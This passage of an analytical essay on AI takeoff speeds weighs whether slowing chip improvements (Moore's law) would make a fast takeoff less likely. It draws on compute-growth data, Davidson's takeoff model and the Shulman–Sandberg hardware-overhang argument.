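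That model treats thinking as the only input to research, though they accept that experiments and equipment would slow progress. Even the lowest limits on software and chips would allow far more extra research effort than the model requires. If a decade brings less than a century's worth of progress, slow experiments are a more likely cause than a lack of room to improve AI.

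## Whether a slower Moore's law makes a fast takeoff less likely

The limits on effective compute are far off, but takeoff could still be slow if computing power grew slowly before reaching them. Only some of the trends people call "Moore's law" are slowing, but many people have heard that Moore's law is slowing and so expect computing power to grow slowly.

### Transistors, prices and total computing power

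Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts from 2021, explains that this number doesn't measure speed or price. Until about 2005, the speed and energy efficiency of ordinary processors rose roughly in step with their transistor counts, so people could use "Moore's law" to refer to all three. After that, speed grew more slowly than transistor counts.

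Growth in transistor density has slowed a great deal. TSMC says its 2-nanometre process fits about 15% more transistors into the area of a typical chip than its 3-nanometre process. At the earlier pace of Moore's law, density would have at least doubled in the two or three years between them.

Designers can also add transistors by using more silicon. NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors, and its 2026 chip, Rubin, has 336 billion. That is about two doublings in four years, which matches Moore's law. But Rubin joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, so each piece has only about twice as many transistors as the H100.

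FLOP/$ has kept rising quickly, by 49% a year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36% to 66% according to Epoch AI. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well. That is a 37-fold improvement per dollar over nine years, or 49% a year.

Total computing power grows even faster, because companies buy more chips as well as better ones. The table combines figures from TSMC, NVIDIA and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in 2026.

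| Measure | Recent growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, TSMC's latest step | 15% in two to three years | 10 to 15 years |
| Transistors per package, H100 to Rubin | 4.2-fold in four years | 1.9 years |
| FLOP/$ of AI chips | 1.49-fold a year | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months |
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5-fold a year | 5 months |

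### How much came from better chips

In Epoch AI's quarterly data, the computing power sold per quarter rose about 40-fold from 2023 to 2025. Spending rose 16-fold (1.2 orders of magnitude, or OOMs) and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold (0.4 OOMs), so better chips supplied about a quarter of the growth measured in OOMs. That share varied a lot from year to year.

| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power bought | Share from better chips, in OOMs |
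|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1-fold | 1.23-fold | 3.8-fold | 15% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.91-fold | 3.1-fold | 57% |

Performance per dollar rises in jumps. It grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then began roughly doubling each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Someone who looked at the data in mid-2024 might have wrongly concluded that growth was nearly over.

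Growth in computing power has already slowed because spending has grown more slowly. The amount of computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, even though chips improved faster over the same period.

These shares are approximate because the data cover chips sold, not chips running, and use peak performance. A shift towards Google's and Amazon's chips also looks like technical progress in the data, even when part of the saving comes from avoiding NVIDIA's margin.

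The split is similar for the largest training runs. Epoch AI finds that their cost has grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold annual gain from better chips gives the roughly fivefold annual growth in training compute. If chips stopped improving but budgets kept growing at the same pace, training compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year.

### The argument for a slower takeoff

The claim that a slower Moore's law makes a fast takeoff less likely has three premises:

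1. A fast takeoff needs rapid growth in compute.
2. That growth depends on better chips.
3. Chips are close to their limit.

Effective compute can grow rapidly without better hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year because of economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. If chips improved 1.49-fold a year, they accounted for only 17% to 25% of that fall, measured in orders of magnitude.

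The largest training run can also grow suddenly without any new chips if one developer takes a larger share of the world's supply. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a scenario in which a company buys most of NVIDIA's or TSMC's output for a year and makes the largest training run 100 times bigger. According to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, this kind of expansion is central to takeoffs that last less than a year. The room for it shrinks as training runs grow. Davidson estimated that there were 3 to 4 orders of magnitude of room for growth in 2022, but that there would be only 1 to 2 by 2030.

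The second premise applies to about a quarter of the recent growth in AI compute. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter is turned into increasingly efficient computers, from an outward one, in which machines build more and more computers of the same efficiency. Since 2023, AI compute has grown mostly outward.

Spending on training can't keep growing at the present rate. If the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year, a $1 billion training run becomes a $300 billion one in under five years. That is about 1% of American GDP, roughly the most Cotra thought anyone would spend. Once budgets grow more slowly, better chips will account for a larger share of the remaining growth in training compute.

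The central estimate in an earlier section left room for a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency before reaching the limit, which would take about 16 years at the recent rate of 40% a year. Progress could slow well before then, and past data show a slowdown. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives growth rates for FLOP/$ equivalent to 84% a year between 1970 and 2008, and 26% between 2008 and 2018.

The slowdown came from slower growth in research spending as well as from physical limits. Growth in cumulative research spending fell from 8.5% to 5.4% a year, while each doubling of spending went from producing 7.1 doublings of FLOP/$ to producing 4.3. Each change explains about half of the slowdown, so a large increase in research spending could reverse part of it. The 49% growth since 2023 is faster than in 2008–2018, though that figure covers only AI chips.

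FLOP/$ can also keep rising after transistors stop improving. *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks down Cotra's estimate of a possible 144-fold gain over about 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of only 3, designs suited to AI a factor of 6, and lower prices a factor of 8. Prices would fall because companies can spread the cost of research and factories over more chips when designs change less often. Slower technical progress helps make those price cuts possible, but each can happen only once.

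### Davidson's eight years without better chips

Davidson's estimate of an eight-year takeoff, which leaves out research done by AI, is a test case. It assumes a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), crossed at an average of about 0.5 OOMs a year. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a continuous growth rate for each source of growth, and dividing that rate by 2.3 converts it to OOMs a year.

| Source of growth | Continuous growth rate | OOMs a year |
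|---|---|---|
| Better software | 31% | 0.13 |
| Better chips (FLOP/$) | 25% | 0.11 |
| More chips worldwide | 22% | 0.10 |
| Larger share of the world's chips | 75% | 0.33, for about three years |

The larger share supplies 1 OOM in total, so the other sources have to supply the remaining 3, which takes 8.9 years at their combined rate of 0.34 OOMs a year. Davidson uses a slightly higher rate of about 0.4, presumably because he expects chip research to speed up as spending on it grows.

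If chips stop improving, software and additional chips supply only 0.23 OOMs a year, and takeoff lasts 13 years. The next table also includes a milder slowdown and a smaller gap of 2 OOMs.

| Growth in FLOP/$ | Takeoff of 4 OOMs | Takeoff of 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at 25% | 8.9 years | 3.0 years |
| Halves | 10.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Stops | 13.0 years | 4.3 years |

Stopping Moore's law completely makes takeoff nearly 50% longer in both cases. This supports the claim that a slower Moore's law would slow takeoff, at least when people do the research.

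However, Davidson based his growth rates on data up to 2022, and recent growth has been much faster. The table below repeats the calculation with the 3.5-fold growth in training costs and the 1.49-fold growth in FLOP/$. For software, it uses 2.7-fold a year, the estimate given earlier for language models from 2012 to 2023.

| Growth rates | With better chips | Without better chips | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
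| Davidson's, from 2023 | 8.9 years | 13.0 years | 4.2 years |
| Recent | 3.5 years | 4.1 years | 7 months |
| Recent, but spending grows at only 22% | 5.7 years | 7.6 years | 1.9 years |

At recent rates, freezing chip technology would add only seven months to takeoff. But training costs would have to rise about 80-fold during the three and a half years of the baseline case, which may be more than anyone can pay. The last row is therefore a useful middle case, in which the freeze makes takeoff a third longer.

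None of these calculations includes AI doing research. In Davidson's simulations, AI research shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, partly by improving chips. In the median results, the doubling time of FLOP/$ falls from 3.1 years a decade before full automation to 1.2 years with two years left, and to four months in the last year. The factory delays described earlier make four months hard to believe, but it is reasonable to think that faster chip progress could be a result of takeoff as well as a cause. Hutter observes that if Solomonoff's argument is right, Moore's law would break down because progress would speed up enormously.

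Davidson also changed his model's inputs one at a time to see which affected takeoff speed most. The compute needed for human-level AI had the largest effect, followed by the size of the gap between 20% and 100% automation. Returns to software research ranked fourth, and returns to hardware research were not among the seven inputs he listed. His ranges presumably did not include a complete stop in chip progress, so the ranking is better evidence about a mild slowdown than about a stop.

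### Hardware waiting for software

A takeoff might also use chips that companies have already bought. A hardware overhang is a stock of chips large enough to run very many or very capable AIs as soon as the right software exists.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from an older argument that computers as powerful as the brain will soon be cheap, and that software for human-level AI will follow within a couple of decades. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's summary of their talk, considers what happens if the software takes much longer.

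Shulman and Sandberg conclude that an early takeoff would start gradually and a late one would be sudden. If researchers know how to build human-level AI but lack the hardware, someone will build it as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. The AI will then use most of that computer, leaving little room for more copies, and progress will depend on how quickly hardware grows. If researchers instead lack the ideas, hardware will keep improving while they search, and when they succeed, they can run many fast copies immediately. Shulman and Sandberg find it hard to make a coherent case for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

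They had some evidence that ideas were the bottleneck. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved as dramatically. They also thought that some research has to happen in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

Salamon (2011) similarly wrote that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run the first AIs far faster than human speed. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) reports a talk in which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed.

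If the missing idea arrives on the same date either way, slower chip progress means a smaller hardware overhang when it does. This weakens the argument people sometimes make that the overhang would allow a fast takeoff even with slower chips. In his summary, Sandberg mentions deliberately slowing Moore's law as a possible precaution, though he doubts that anyone would want to do it.

Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence*, that rapid hardware progress makes takeoff more explosive. He reasoned that when hardware improves quickly, programmers spend less time exploring what each generation of computers can do. They are therefore less likely to discover human-level AI on the weakest hardware that could run it, and more likely to have spare computing power when they do discover it.

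Still, an overhang can grow without better chips. If the total computing power of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would grow about 100-fold in five years. If chips stopped improving but spending kept growing at the same rate, total computing power would grow 1.68-fold a year, or 13-fold in five years, making the overhang about a seventh as large. The breakthrough would have to come almost four years later to benefit from the same 100-fold increase.

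Existing data centres have far more computing capacity than the brain is estimated to have. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, the same as the standard estimate for the brain. With software as efficient as the brain, that one site could run about 1.5 million human-speed AIs. The brain estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and real programs don't reach a chip's peak speed, but the number would still be large after a substantial downward correction.

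Software seems less likely to be the only bottleneck than it did in 2010. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and AI has improved enormously along with it. The overhang argument now fits best with the view that current methods will never reach human level and that something quite different is needed. On that view, a great many chips should already be available when the new method is discovered.

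In the other half of their argument, Shulman and Sandberg assumed that the first human-level AI would use most of the hardware its developers could afford, but training a neural network takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Davidson's best guesses are 10^36 FLOP to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms and 10^16 FLOP per second to run it. With some other assumptions, these estimates imply that the world could run about 10 trillion copies by the time someone had trained it.

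The ratio of training compute to running compute does not depend on the price of chips. Slower chip progress could delay a training run by years, but once it finished, the developers could run about as many copies of the model. This may be why Muehlhauser (2012) can argue for an intelligence explosion while explicitly not assuming that Moore's law will continue.

### Forecasts of slower compute growth

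Epoch AI thinks recent growth in training compute, costs and data centres will probably continue through 2030, although it has warned that growth may slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer. Other forecasters expect a larger slowdown and draw different conclusions from it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that this decade's growth depends on gains companies can make only once, such as moving from small training budgets to enormous ones. He therefore expects human-level AI to arrive by around the end of the decade or else take much longer. But he does not expect a slow takeoff, because he thinks automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, whenever they arrive.

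In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assume that the length of task AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute, then apply OpenAI's compute projections. In one case, AI that can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than it would under a simple extrapolation of the trend. Their model assumes there is no software explosion, so it can't be used to determine whether slower compute growth would prevent one.

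Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a 40% chance that takeoff lasts more than five years, partly because when takeoff begins, chips may be near the limits of the current paradigm and developers may already be using as large a share of the world's chips as they can. Both are more likely if human-level AI arrives late, so Davidson associates a late arrival with a slow takeoff, while Shulman and Sandberg associate it with a sudden one.

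Shulman and Sandberg disagree with Davidson because they assume different causes of delay. Shulman and Sandberg assume that AI is late because nobody has had the right idea, and that chips accumulate in the meantime, while Davidson assumes that AI is late because it needs a huge amount of compute, which developers are already straining to provide. In Davidson's simulations, lowering the median training requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP brings the median arrival date forward by almost ten years and shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. The lower requirement causes both changes, so this result doesn't show that slower chip progress would make takeoff slower.

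### A later start or a slower takeoff

The effect of slower chips depends on what is holding AI back when they slow down.

| What is missing | Effect of slower chips on arrival | Effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Small, unless finding the ideas takes large experiments | Fewer AIs at the start, so research speeds up less |
| Compute | Later | About as many AIs at the start, but compute grows more slowly afterwards |

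If takeoff still requires new ideas, five years without better chips would leave developers with about a seventh of the computing power they would otherwise have had. Takeoff would start noticeably slower, but not drastically so. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, even having a tenth as many chips reduces the initial speed-up of software research from 15 times to about 8 times.

If developers still need more compute, the delay from slower chip progress depends on how much more they need. If they need three orders of magnitude more effective compute, they would get there in 2.6 years at recent growth rates, or in 3.1 years if chips stopped improving, a delay of about six months.

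A slower Moore's law would do more to lengthen a slow takeoff than to prevent a fast one, because progress in a fast takeoff would come mostly from software. At the recent rate of 2.7-fold a year, software efficiency doubles about 1.4 times a year. With the eightfold speed-up that Davidson and Houlden use as their median, it would double about 11 times in a year if the pace then stayed the same. Chips improving at 49% a year would add about 0.6 doublings. A takeoff this fast would be over before slower chip progress made much difference, whereas a takeoff that lasted a decade would be fully affected.

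The main exception is if software research stalls without more compute for experiments. Slower chip progress would then make a fast takeoff less likely, because the takeoff would need the supply of compute to keep growing. Even then, spending would matter slightly more than chip technology. At recent rates, spending growth alone would increase the computing power sold each quarter 1.68-fold a year, compared with 1.49-fold from chip improvements alone.
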